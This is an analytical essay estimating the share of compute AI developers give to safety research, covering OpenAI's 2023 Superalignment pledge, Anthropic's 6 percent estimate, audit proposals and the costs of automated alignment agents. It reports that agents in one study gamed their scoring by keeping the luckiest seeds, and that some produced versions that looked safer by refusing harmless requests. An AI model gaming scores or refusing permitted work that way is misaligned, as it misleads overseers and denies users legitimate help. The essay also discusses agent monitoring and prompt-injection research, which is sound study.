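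The fleet then grew about 17-fold in two years, to 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025. The same 20,600 H100e would have been 5.3 percent of the fleet at the end of 2024 and 1.2 percent a year later. The table compares the readings of the pledge that Kahn's source listed with the popular reading, that OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it has each year.

| Reading of the pledge | Compute owed (H100e) | As a share of the fleet at the end of 2025 |
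|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of the 2023 stock for all four years | 20,600 | 1.2% |
| 5 percent of the 2023 stock in each of four years | 5,150 | 0.3% |
| 1 percent of the 2023 stock for three years, then 17 percent | 1,030, then 17,510 | 0.06%, then 1.0% |
| 20 percent of each year's compute | 20,600 at the end of 2023; 348,600 at the end of 2025 | 20% |

The size of the pledge depends heavily on the date used to measure OpenAI's compute. If OpenAI's fleet was growing as fast in late 2023 as it did afterwards, it was only half as large in July as in December. Twenty percent would then be about 10,300 H100e, or 0.6 percent of the fleet at the end of 2025. Counting contracts raises the estimate, since secured compute includes chips on order and OpenAI may already have signed for much of what it received later. If by July 2023 it had contracted for everything it was running at the end of 2024,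 about 386,000 H100e, the pledge would be 77,200 H100e, or 4.4 percent of the fleet at the end of 2025.

The calculation also treats the pledge as a fixed amount of computing power. If OpenAI had meant a fixed sum of money, that money would have bought more compute each year as chips became cheaper. But the general result doesn't depend on fine details. Even with the generous assumption about contracts, OpenAI could have kept its promise in full and still been giving the problem less than 5 percent of its compute by the end of 2025. If the fleet continued to grow fourfold each year, the 20,600 H100e would be about 0.15 percent of it when the four years end in July 2027.

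The 1.2 percent in the table is the full pledge as a share of OpenAI's fleet in late 2025, so it doesn't support the New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent, which is for a team that OpenAI disbanded in May 2024. The fleet was much smaller then, probably about 170,000 H100e, and the full pledge of 20,600 would have been 12 percent of it. If the New Yorker's figure is a share of all of OpenAI's compute, the team had between 1,700 and 3,400 H100e, at most a sixth of what OpenAI pledged.

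### Which readings the evidence rules out

The announcement rules out the popular reading that OpenAI promised 20 percent of its compute every year, so nobody can fairly claim that the 2023 pledge obliges it to give alignment research some 350,000 H100e. OpenAI is partly to blame for the confusion, because it passed up a good opportunity to correct it in its reply to the senators.

If OpenAI promised the Superalignment team the full 20 percent of its 2023 stock of compute from the outset, it broke that promise. Kahn's sources all agree on this, and Leike's complaint is consistent with it. OpenAI has disputed who the compute was for, but it has not claimed that the team received it.

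The evidence that OpenAI fell behind is weaker if the pledge meant an even spread of 5 percent a year. A team on that schedule would never have had close to 20 percent, so Kahn's main finding doesn't show that it was behind. The New Yorker's figure of 1 to 2 percent is more useful. If the pledge is measured against the stock at the end of 2023, an even spread would have given the team 5 percent of the fleet at that point and 3 percent in May 2024, both well above the New Yorker's figure. But if the stock in July 2023 was only half as large, those shares fall to 2.5 and 1.5 percent, and a team with 2 percent would have been roughly on schedule by spring 2024. The estimates are too rough to show whether the team was behind schedule.

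If OpenAI planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year, its pledge can't be judged until July 2027. There is a reasonable technical case for such a schedule, because Sutskever and Leike planned to use vast amounts of compute after they had built an automated researcher, and 25 people may have struggled to make good use of 20,600 H100e before then. But it seems more likely that OpenAI had no plan for delivering the compute than that it had a sensible plan to deliver it late. The team asked for extra capacity in its first year and OpenAI turned it down, though a company that planned to deliver most of the compute later could have granted some of those requests as an advance. One of Kahn's sources also said that OpenAI never told the team how it would spread the compute over the four years.

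Other teams may have used some of the promised compute on superintelligence alignment, as the announcement allowed, but only OpenAI's internal records could show how much. The company reassesses compute budgets every quarter, so it should have a record of what each team received, although it would still have to decide which projects counted.

The broad reading that Kwon and Altman gave in 2024 is just as hard to test from outside, but OpenAI could satisfy it easily. The company reported a monitoring overhead of roughly 20 percent in August 2026. At that rate, if monitoring counted as safety work, OpenAI could use the whole 20,600 H100e to check agents running on 103,000 H100e, about 6 percent of its fleet at the end of 2025. It could then truthfully say that it had kept the promise, even if it had run no experiments on how to align a superintelligent system.

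## How large the safety share is now

The most direct figure for a current safety share comes from an estimate Anthropic published in September. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6 percent of the compute the company used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety work.

### What the 6 percent covers

Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) lists alignment, evaluations and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) as examples of what Anthropic counted as safety work. Alignment research alone therefore got less than the full 6 percent. Some evaluations are routine tests before a release, which a narrow count of safety research would leave out. If evaluations took, say, a third of the safety compute, 4 percent would remain for all other safety work.

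The figure probably excludes agent monitoring, which Anthropic reported separately. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and an automated monitor checked every action before it went ahead. It blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions that month. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 of them a week for further automated review. This monitoring must take a good deal of compute, but little of it would help researchers learn how to align a stronger model.

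Anthropic labelled the jobs itself, on a best-effort basis. It counted evenly mixed work as capability, which lowers the safety share, but labelling mistakes could raise it. Because capability research used almost 16 times as much compute as safety research that week, mislabelling 2 percent of capability compute as safety would add nearly 2 points to the safety share. Mislabelling 10 percent of safety compute as capability would subtract only about 0.6 points.

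A week is also short compared with a large training run, which can last for months. The developer in the earlier example has 500,000 H100e in research, 30,000 of them on safety. If a training run using 200,000 of the 500,000 ends and those chips serve customers until the next run starts, safety's share of research compute rises from 6 to 10 percent, even though the developer is doing no more safety research than before.

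The July figure of 6 percent covers only one week, so it cannot show whether the safety share is rising or falling. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, four times as much as in the same quarter of 2025, according to Gan. If research compute also quadrupled over that year, the safety share could have fallen from 12 to 6 percent, with safety compute only doubling, or risen from 3 to 6 percent, with safety compute growing eightfold.

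The estimate makes it unlikely that Anthropic gave safety close to 20 percent of its research compute that week. That would require another 14 percent to have gone to safety work that Anthropic counted as capability, more than twice what it counted as safety.

Anthropic also estimated that safety got about 12 percent of the compute for research that AI carried out itself, twice its share of research compute as a whole. On these figures, safety compute was about twice as likely as capability compute to go to AI-driven work, however large that work was. For example, if AI-driven work used a quarter of all research compute, it used half of the safety compute but only 23 percent of the capability compute. Safety research at Anthropic therefore seems at least as far along as capability research in handing its compute to AI agents. One possible reason is that very large training runs, which people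 still plan and direct, take up much of the capability compute.

According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic warns that compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research depends more on human expertise. Infobae adds that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. Both points are fair, though a company with a low safety share has an obvious reason to make them. Gan similarly assumes in his model that half of what a developer learns about safety at its usual share needs no dedicated compute, for example because it can study models already in use. But none of this shows whether Anthropic's safety researchers would have used more compute if they could have got it.

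### Converting it to a share of all compute

Six percent of Anthropic's research compute is a smaller percentage of its total compute. That percentage depends on how much of the total goes to research, which outsiders don't know exactly, so the table shows it for four possible research shares.

| Research as a share of all compute | Where the assumption comes from | Safety as a share of all compute |
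|---|---|---|
| 50% | Gan's starting assumption for capability research, taken here as all research | 3.0% |
| 60% | Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's spending in 2025 | 3.6% |
| 66% | Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026, without paying customers or free users | 4.0% |
| 73% | The same period, without paying customers only | 4.4% |

The last two rows come from Anthropic's registration statement, and both include more than research. As Gan points out, the 73 percent includes free users and Anthropic's internal use as well as research. Subtracting Tom's Hardware's upper estimate for free users leaves 66 percent, which still includes any use of Claude by the company's lawyers or accountants.

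Research would be as low as half of all compute only if internal use of that kind took about 16 percent, which seems like a lot for office work. Research could also be higher than 73 percent, because 27 percent is an upper limit on what paying customers used. The figures are also in dollars and cover six months, while the safety estimate covers a single week just after that period. If that week was typical, the best guess seems to be that safety research gets about 3.5 to 4.5 percent of all Anthropic's compute.

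The research share can change quickly too. According to figures Gan cites, OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. A safety team with a steady 6 percent of research compute would have fallen from 4.5 to 3 percent of all compute because the company was serving more customers.

Even at 3 percent, the amount of compute is large. Epoch AI's median estimate gives Anthropic 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. At that size, 3 to 4.4 percent would be about 36,000 to 52,000 H100e, and the fleet has probably grown since. OpenAI's whole 2023 pledge came to about 20,600 H100e on the main estimate. Anthropic may therefore have been using more compute for safety in July 2026 than OpenAI had promised to superintelligence alignment three years earlier, although 20 percent sounds far more generous than 6. (If OpenAI's pledge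 also covered chips on order, it could have been as large as 77,200 H100e, and the comparison is much less clear.)

Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, or about $228 million a week. A six percent share for safety research would have been about $14 million a week, with the other $214 million going to capability research and internal use.

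### Why outsiders can't check the figure

Outsiders can't work out Anthropic's safety share from its registration statement, which puts both safety research and the training of the next model under research and development. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving customers.

A pool like this makes sense for a company short of chips, since managers can move capacity to wherever they need it that day. But it means the 6 percent figure comes from a special labelling exercise, which Anthropic would have to repeat to produce another. Investors cannot tell from the accounts whether safety's share has risen since July.

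Anthropic has promised two things that would help. Mint reports that the company plans to publish the new metrics regularly. Anthropic also says it will embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams, to monitor key metrics such as these. The evaluators could catch mistakes that no reader of a blog post could find if they can read the job records and challenge the labels, but they will know little more than the public does if they receive only the finished percentages. Anthropic says it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated to slow down frontier AI, so readers would have to separate that effect from a change in the company's own priorities.

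### What other developers disclose

None of OpenAI's best-known percentages gives the share of compute that it uses for safety research now. It pledged 20 percent in 2023, and its monitoring overhead in August 2026 was also 20 percent. The reported 1 to 2 percent refers to a team that it disbanded in 2024.

Epoch AI estimates the total compute of Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI but doesn't split it by purpose, so the estimates don't show what share went to safety. At the end of 2025, 1 percent of the estimated total was about 16,000 H100e at DeepMind, 10,000 at Meta's laboratory and 6,000 at SpaceXAI. A 3 percent share at DeepMind would therefore have been more compute than a 7 percent share at SpaceXAI.

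The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. Its questionnaire, *FLI Index 2025 Winter Anthropic* (2025), invites Anthropic to present further information about how it manages the risks of advanced AI, and a panel of independent experts considers the answers when it evaluates the company. The answers can reveal policies that a company hasn't described elsewhere. They are less useful for measuring safety's share of compute, because any percentage would be self-reported and the panel would need to know what the company had counted.

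In September Anthropic suggested that other developers publish measurements like its own, while admitting that the industry has no standard way to make them. In November OpenAI instead published the perplexity of its models, a measure of how well a model predicts text before further training turns it into a product (thezvi, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models this way and use the results in shared safety standards. He said publishing the numbers took some thought because they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. A breakdown of compute would also help competitors, which is probably one reason developers don't publish one.

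Perplexity can show how fast models are improving, but not how much compute goes to making them safe. It does point to a weakness in compute figures, which don't show how efficiently the compute is used. Tenobrus, who works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued in a personal capacity that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. If capability researchers learn to get twice as much from each chip and safety researchers don't, safety falls behind even though its share of compute stays the same. Perplexity also misses some of the improvement in models. thezvi notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 get similar scores although they came out almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training that perplexity doesn't measure.

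In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, six AI and chip companies agreed in September 2026 to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their models and to let independent auditors assess their controls. Gan notes that the accord does not set an amount of compute for safety research.

### Counting papers

Without figures for compute, people have counted publications instead. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, the January 2026 analysis that used an AI model to sort publications by title, covered 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. The OpenAI posts go back to 2016 and the Anthropic posts to 2021, while DeepMind's index starts in 2023. Safety's share of publications was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. The author concluded from the decline that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company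 mostly dates from 2023.

The fall at Anthropic may not reflect a cut in safety research. The author suggested that the people who work on products such as Claude Code had become more vocal. A reader of the cross-posted version pointed out that the count had missed a separate alignment blog, and that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only there. The author agreed that a second version should include that blog. If Anthropic moved more of its safety writing there over the years, the count would show a decline even without a cut in research.

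Another reader raised the more serious problem that developers rarely publish research that makes their frontier models stronger. A count of publications therefore misses much of the capability work that safety research competes with, and overstates safety's share. DeepMind's count also has an error in the other direction, because the company publishes a lot of scientific research that has little to do with its Gemini models. This makes safety's share look smaller than it would in a count of work on language models alone. The author replied that successful results would surely be published within about six months, but the reader thought only non-public data could answer the question. The reader seems to be right, at least about compute, since a developer that found a cheaper way to train its next model would have good reason to keep it secret.

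Because the errors are this large and differ by company, the count can't be used to rank the three developers. The author acknowledged that the confidence intervals, though fairly narrow, overlapped or nearly did. The results are more useful as evidence of what each company wants the public to read.

Suppose the developer in the example employs 1,000 researchers, 200 of them on safety. The safety researchers publish 60 papers a year. The other 800 publish 40, because most of what they learn is a trade secret. Safety then accounts for 60 percent of the papers and 20 percent of the staff, but still 6 percent of research compute. Each safety researcher has 150 H100e on average, and each capability researcher has almost 590. All three percentages are accurate, so a company that wanted to look committed to safety could report the highest one.

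The difference in compute between real projects can be even larger. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a safety study, published by Anthropic in April 2026, in which Claude did the research with roughly $18,000 of compute. That is less than 0.01% of what Anthropic spent in an average week on compute for training, research and internal use. In a count of publications, the study would count the same as a post about a model that took months to train.

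### Counting staff

Headcounts avoid some of these problems because they include researchers who publish nothing. They are a reasonable measure of safety work that depends mainly on people, such as thinking through how a model might deceive its developers, but a much weaker measure of compute. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 members when the company disbanded it, but no one could tell from that number alone whether the team was using 1 percent of the company's chips or 10 percent.

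Headcounts will also become less informative as AI does more of the research. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic defines "leads" as being able to complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. A headcount would treat a safety researcher who supervises a hundred agents the same as one who works alone. Counting agents isn't much better, because one agent may spend the day reading files while another launches experiments on thousands of chips.

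Staff figures are most useful next to compute figures. If a fifth of a developer's researchers work on safety and use 6 percent of its research compute, either their work needs fewer chips or they can't get the chips they want. It would help to know how developers split the budget for each kind of research between compute and salaries. The clearest evidence of a shortage would be a record of how often safety researchers asked for compute and how often managers refused. Sources inside OpenAI described such refusals in 2024, and outsiders learned more about the Superalignment team's position from those accounts than from its headcount.

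### Proposals for regular disclosure

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that companies regularly report how much compute they use for AI research and development, safety research and serving outside customers, and have third-party auditors verify the reports. He intends this as a first step towards slowing down frontier AI. His main argument is that almost any limit on inputs to AI research is unenforceable if a company can do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. The same argument applies to the safety share, because a company could raise the reported percentage by leaving out chips used for other work.

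Under the reporting system Dean and Larsen describe, a company would log each job's type, who ran it, the model and data involved, the type of chip and the number of chip-hours. In one invented entry, a single researcher's training job uses 96,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200s. The company would then adjust for the different strengths of its chips, sort research jobs into capability and other research, and publish the totals.

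One version of Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure gives 64 percent of all compute to capability research and 4 percent to other research. Other research therefore gets about 6 percent of research compute, the same as Anthropic's estimate. The match doesn't support that estimate, because the sample's numbers are illustrative and Dean and Larsen may have had Anthropic's figure in mind.

Someone would still have to decide which jobs belong in which category. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition meant to work even if companies redescribe their work to get around it. Westover and Sheffield would rather count a harmless job as capability research than miss one that speeds up AI progress, and they don't worry much about jobs that use little compute. This makes sense for a limit on capability research, but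 it would produce a low estimate of the safety share, much as Anthropic's rule does. A company that reported 6 percent under such a definition might be giving considerably more of its compute to safety.

The accuracy of the audit is a bigger problem for measuring safety research. Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their method is too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried hard to mislead the auditors. If that means 6 percentage points of a company's total compute, auditors could detect a fall in capability research from 64 percent to 20. But 6 points is more than the entire share Anthropic seems to give to safety, so auditors couldn't tell whether a company had doubled its safety research or ended it.

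A check of the safety share could be narrower. A company that wants to look safer has no reason to hide safety research, so an auditor could confirm the total number of chips and then examine only the jobs the company claims as safety work. At Anthropic's July figures, the auditor would examine about 6 percent of the company's research compute.

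## What automated alignment research spends compute on

An automated alignment researcher uses inference whenever it reads a paper, writes code or decides what to try next, and it needs experiment compute to train, modify and test the models it studies. Experiments can also use a lot of inference. To test whether a model lies under pressure, an agent may ask it hundreds of questions and have a second model grade the answers. That inference counts as experiment compute because a human researcher running the same test would need it too.

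How compute is split between running agents and running their experiments varies greatly between kinds of alignment work. With the compute Anthropic seems to give safety research, it could run tens of thousands of agents that only read and write, or a few dozen that each use 1,000 chips for experiments.

### The April 2026 study

Claude's roughly $18,000 study was on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied the same problem in 2023. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and a student with 4 billion. Both are tiny compared with frontier models, and each training run took less than two hours. The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers, where 0 percent means it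 does no better than its teacher and 100 percent means it does as well as if it had learned from correct labels.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 percent of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 percent in five days while sharing results and code. The agents worked a total of 800 hours at about $22.50 per agent-hour, so their research cost about $18,000.

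That price includes the experiments. Wen and colleagues describe it as "compute and API calls", and Anthropic's summary, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), describes it as tokens and model training expenses. Anthropic later shortened this to "roughly $18,000 in compute" in *When AI builds itself*, which makes it less clear that the sum covers both tokens and training.

The $18,000 total isn't broken down into inference and experiments. A later study put inference for a similar agent at about $4 an hour. At that rate, 800 hours would have cost $3,200, leaving $14,800, or more than four fifths of the total, for experiments. This is only a rough guide, because the agents in the two studies ran on different models and worked in different ways.

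The $18,000 also seems to cover only the run that reached 97 percent, not the many development runs before it or the later tests of some of the methods on other tasks. Wen and colleagues also ran a second team of nine agents without giving each one a different direction to explore. Those agents soon settled on similar ideas and recovered a little less than three times as much of the gap as the two people had. How the agents divided up the work therefore made a large difference to how much of the gap they recovered with their compute.

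The 97 percent figure also warrants some caution. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some gamed the scoring, for example by training with many random starting points and keeping the luckiest result. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. The best method recovered 94 percent of the gap on new mathematics tasks but only 47 percent on new coding tasks.

### From reading to retraining

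Reading and theory need almost no experiment compute. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), four agents surveyed the published research on a problem before other agents began to propose solutions. An agent in that study cost $4 an hour, while human researchers were paid $150 an hour. An agent that only reads and reasons might cost more than $4 an hour, since it never waits for a training run to finish.

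Checking theory can take a lot of compute, though. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that alignment research includes important "fuzzy" tasks that are hard to supervise, so the results could look convincing and still contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A developer could add more agents as reviewers, which takes only inference, but they may well miss the same errors. Where a theory predicts how models behave, an experiment is a better check.

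Tests on small models take little compute. Chen and colleagues studied ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a way to retrain the model, tried it for about half an hour on one Nvidia H200, and used the score to choose its next idea. An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100 but more memory.

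An hour on such a chip probably costs Anthropic about $2. Dividing its compute spending in the second quarter of 2026 by its estimated fleet at the end of 2025 gives $2.14 per H100e-hour, and the fleet has probably grown since, which would lower the figure. At $2 an hour, training all 1,601 methods that the agents proposed would have cost about $1,600, while the agents' own inference would have cost up to $9,600. Scoring the trained models would add to the cost of the experiments, but at this scale the agents may still use more compute than their experiments.

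The April agents probably spent more compute on experiments because they could train models whenever they wanted. One of their best methods trained 16 copies of the student and combined their answers. Chen and colleagues set a much tighter limit of one chip and half an hour, which they say is why few of their agents' methods used reinforcement learning.

Some interpretability work fits within the same limit. About a quarter of the 1,601 methods used activation steering, which finds a pattern in a model's internal activity that goes with some behaviour, then strengthens or weakens it. The best method against sycophancy steered a copy of the model away from agreeing with users, then trained the original to imitate the copy. Tools meant to describe everything a frontier model represents need much more compute, because researchers have to run the model on a very large amount of text, record its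 internal activity, and often train a second network to break that activity into parts people can understand.

Experiments quickly become the main cost as models get larger. Chen and colleagues also ran twelve agents for a week on a 32-billion-parameter model and another twelve on a 72-billion-parameter model. Each agent had eight H100s, so each run had 16,128 H100-hours available for training. At $2 per H100-hour, that would cost about $32,000 per run, compared with $8,000 for the agents' inference.

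| Size of the model studied | Trained versions | Chip-hours per version |
|---|---|---|
| 2–7 billion parameters | 1,601 | about 0.5 |
| 32 billion | 341 | about 47 |
| 72 billion | 227 | about 71 |

The figures for the two larger models include failed attempts and any time the chips sat idle, so they overstate what a single training run needs. They also reflect a harder task, because these agents had to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once.

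More compute didn't always help. The agents working on the 72-billion-parameter model found their best solution with 80 hours left, then submitted 112 more versions without improving on it. Many versions looked safer only because they refused more harmless requests, so Chen and colleagues rejected them. Almost half the compute in that run produced no better method, though the failures may have taught the researchers something.

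Chen and colleagues also had an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 work on a frontier model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had been through only the first part of its alignment training. The agent could create training data but couldn't invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions. The best used only about 2,400 examples and scored 65 percent on an alignment test, against 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Adding a short round of training to an existing model takes much less compute than training a new one, because the developer has already done most of the training.

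Retraining a frontier model from scratch would take more compute than any other kind of alignment experiment. Researchers might need to do this to learn whether removing certain material from the training data prevents a harmful tendency, or whether a behavior taught early lasts through the rest of training. A full comparison would take two runs, one with the change and one without. The developer may be training one of these models anyway, and then the experiment would add only one run.

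### How many agents Anthropic's safety compute could run

Two reports support the figure of $5.56 billion given earlier for Anthropic's compute spending in the second quarter of 2026. Sacra, which researches private companies, reports that Anthropic's revenue that quarter was 2.08 times its compute and infrastructure expense. Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) puts the revenue at more than $11.5 billion. Together, the two figures imply an expense of about $5.5 billion.

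If 73 percent of the $5.56 billion went to research, and safety got 6 percent of that, as in Anthropic's estimate for one week in July, safety research would have had about $244 million. Running an agent like those in the April study for all 2,184 hours of the quarter, at $22.50 an hour, would cost about $49,000, so the money would pay for roughly 5,000 of them.

This is an illustration, and Anthropic couldn't give agents all of that compute. Its human researchers already use some of it for their own experiments, some goes to testing new models, and the 73 percent covers more than research.

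The figure of $22.50 may overstate Anthropic's cost, because Wen and colleagues may have counted inference at the price customers pay. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was almost seven times what it spent on compute to serve paying customers. Inference that costs a customer $4 might therefore cost Anthropic about 60 cents. If $4 of the $22.50 was inference, the lower cost would raise the number of agents from 5,000 to about 5,800. The increase is small because most of the money goes to experiments.

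The number depends much more on how many chips each agent needs. The table's figures are for the same $244 million budget, assuming that inference costs $4 per agent-hour, each H100 costs $2 an hour, and the agents use their chips all quarter.

| H100s for each agent's experiments | Cost per agent-hour | Agents the budget supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4 | 28,000 |
| 1 | $6 | 18,600 |
| 8 | $20 | 5,600 |
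| 100 | $204 | 550 |
| 1,000 | $2,004 | 56 |
| 10,000 | $20,004 | 5 or 6 |

Halving the price of inference would double the number of theory-only agents that a fixed budget could run. If each agent also used eight H100s for experiments, the number would rise by about 11 percent, and with 100 H100s each, by only 1 percent. Cheaper agents therefore do little for research on large models unless they also find ways to learn more from each experiment.

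The budget can grow quickly. Sacra reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense reached $9.86 billion in the third quarter. At the same percentages and hourly cost, that would support about 8,700 agents like those in the April study. But Anthropic bought a lot of expensive short-term compute that quarter, so its supply of chips probably grew less than its spending.

### Why cheap results may need costly confirmation

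A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Wen and colleagues tried one of the April agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The method uses the strong model's existing preferences between pairs of answers to correct the weak teacher's labels. The best version raised the score by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. On the production data, the strong model's preferences were too weak to be of much use.

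This was a single early trial, and the researchers suspect that a better way of measuring the preferences might have worked. The trial also seems to have tested a weaker method than Anthropic's summary suggests. The summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the description in the original matches a method that had recovered 78 percent of the gap. The method that recovered 97 percent may not have been tried on a production model.

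Experiments on small models can make a method look better or worse than it would on a frontier model. Wen and colleagues found that methods based on reinforcement learning mostly failed on their small models, which weren't capable enough, but they think such methods might work on stronger ones. An agent that experiments only on small models could therefore discard a method that would work on a frontier model.

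Some of the most important failures may not appear in small models, because a model has to be fairly capable before it can carry out a long deception or recognise a test. Chen and colleagues note that new or rare failures often have no test yet, so agents have no score to improve. They also expect some failures to appear only when a model works on a task for days, so researchers would need many long runs to observe them reliably. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

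There is some evidence that results obtained with little compute carry over to larger models. When Chen and colleagues applied their agents' methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, the improvements held up. But those larger models can have had at most about 33 billion parameters, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive a long period of reinforcement learning on other tasks. That matters because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to make models more capable.

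A developer would also want to know how a safety method affects the model's other capabilities. In the small-model experiments, Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if it clearly made the model less capable. With a few hundred test questions, a score could fall by about 11 points before they could be sure the drop was real. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten of the best methods, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points, which would be a serious problem in a commercial product. Halving the margin of error takes about four times as many questions, so even a more careful test of the same small model would need more compute.

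Confirming that a method works could be much more expensive than finding it. Suppose a test on a frontier model takes 10,000 H100e for 30 days. At $2 per H100e-hour, it would cost $14.4 million, as much as 800 studies like the one in April, and agents could find hundreds of promising methods in that many studies. The $244 million in the earlier example would pay for about 17 such tests in a quarter if Anthropic spent it on nothing else.

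Developers would therefore need a good way to choose which methods to test. They could try each method on a somewhat larger model first and drop the ones that fail, although this would also drop methods that work only on the most capable models. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which experiments will succeed, and looking for short tests that use little compute and predict the results of long ones.

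Chen and colleagues also have some early evidence on how long agents should keep searching on small models. One failure they studied was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. In a separate safety audit, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 8.7. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking brought this down to 2.5, and the winning method to 2.1. For deception, too, the middle method did about as well as the winner. They audited only four methods for each of these two failures, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere. If it does, a developer would often learn more by testing a fairly good method on a larger model than by running agents longer to improve their score on a small one.

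## Whether more AI researchers can make up for scarce compute

AI agents cost little compared with experiments on large models, so a developer that gives safety research few chips might hope to make up for it with more agents, or cleverer ones. Whether this would work depends on how easily research labour can replace compute. A small safety share does little harm if a hundred agents can reason their way to a result that would otherwise take a month on 10,000 chips. But if every promising idea still needs that month of testing, most of the agents will be waiting for chips. Economists have a standard formula for such problems, and several have applied it to AI research.

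### A formula for research output

Let L be research labour (the thinking that people and AI agents do), C experiment compute and Y research output. Each is a multiple of its level today, so all three start at 1. If labour and compute matter equally at the start, the formula is:

Y = (0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × C^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily labour can replace compute. The formula assumes that σ stays the same however much labour and compute a developer uses. The letter ρ (rho) carries the same information as σ and only makes the formula shorter. At σ = 1 the formula would require dividing by zero, so economists use its limit, Y = √(L × C). Labour and compute are complements if σ is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

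The table shows how output changes if AI agents raise L a hundredfold, first with today's compute and then with four times as much experiment compute.

| σ | Output with L = 100, C = 1 | Highest possible output with C = 1 | Output with L = 100, C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 | 7.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 32 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | no limit | 36 |

When σ is below 1, adding labour cannot raise output above a ceiling. ρ is then negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, and output approaches C × 2^(−1/ρ). At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is 2 × C, and a hundredfold increase in labour brings output to 99 percent of it. The ceiling is proportional to C, so if safety's share of compute rises fourfold and experiments get the same fraction of it as before, the ceiling also rises fourfold, from 2 to 8. At σ = 2, the same increase in compute raises output by only a fifth, because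 the agents' labour already substitutes fairly well for compute.

A safety team would probably run its agents, like its experiments, on its own compute allocation. If the team used a quadrupled share to run four times as many of both, its output would rise exactly fourfold at any σ. So σ matters most when labour grows without extra chips, for example because a new model reasons better or needs less compute to run. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) accounts for this in its version of the formula by counting labour as the human staff plus the number of AI researchers that the developer's inference compute can run, a number that grows as algorithms improve.

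More output in this sense doesn't bring proportionally more discoveries, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Whitfill and Wu therefore assume that the pace of progress depends on output raised to a power of at most 1. With a power of 0.7, ten times the output would make progress about five times as fast. Their model also allows for ideas getting harder to find.

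### Estimates from what developers bought

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each observation, they compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. A developer that keeps its costs down will use more compute per researcher when researchers become more expensive relative to compute, and σ is the strength of that response.

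This gave a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which means that developers used about six times as much compute per researcher when wages doubled relative to the price of compute. On this estimate, labour and compute would be strong substitutes, and a hundredfold increase in labour would raise output about 35-fold in the worked example.

But a fixed amount of compute allows fewer experiments on the largest models as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the analysis with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of compute. They defined this number as research compute divided by the compute that the developer used to train its models that year. This gave an estimate for σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. σ cannot be negative in this formula, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labour and experiments work only in fixed proportions,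 like bicycle frames and wheels, and a hundred times the labour adds nothing without more experiments.

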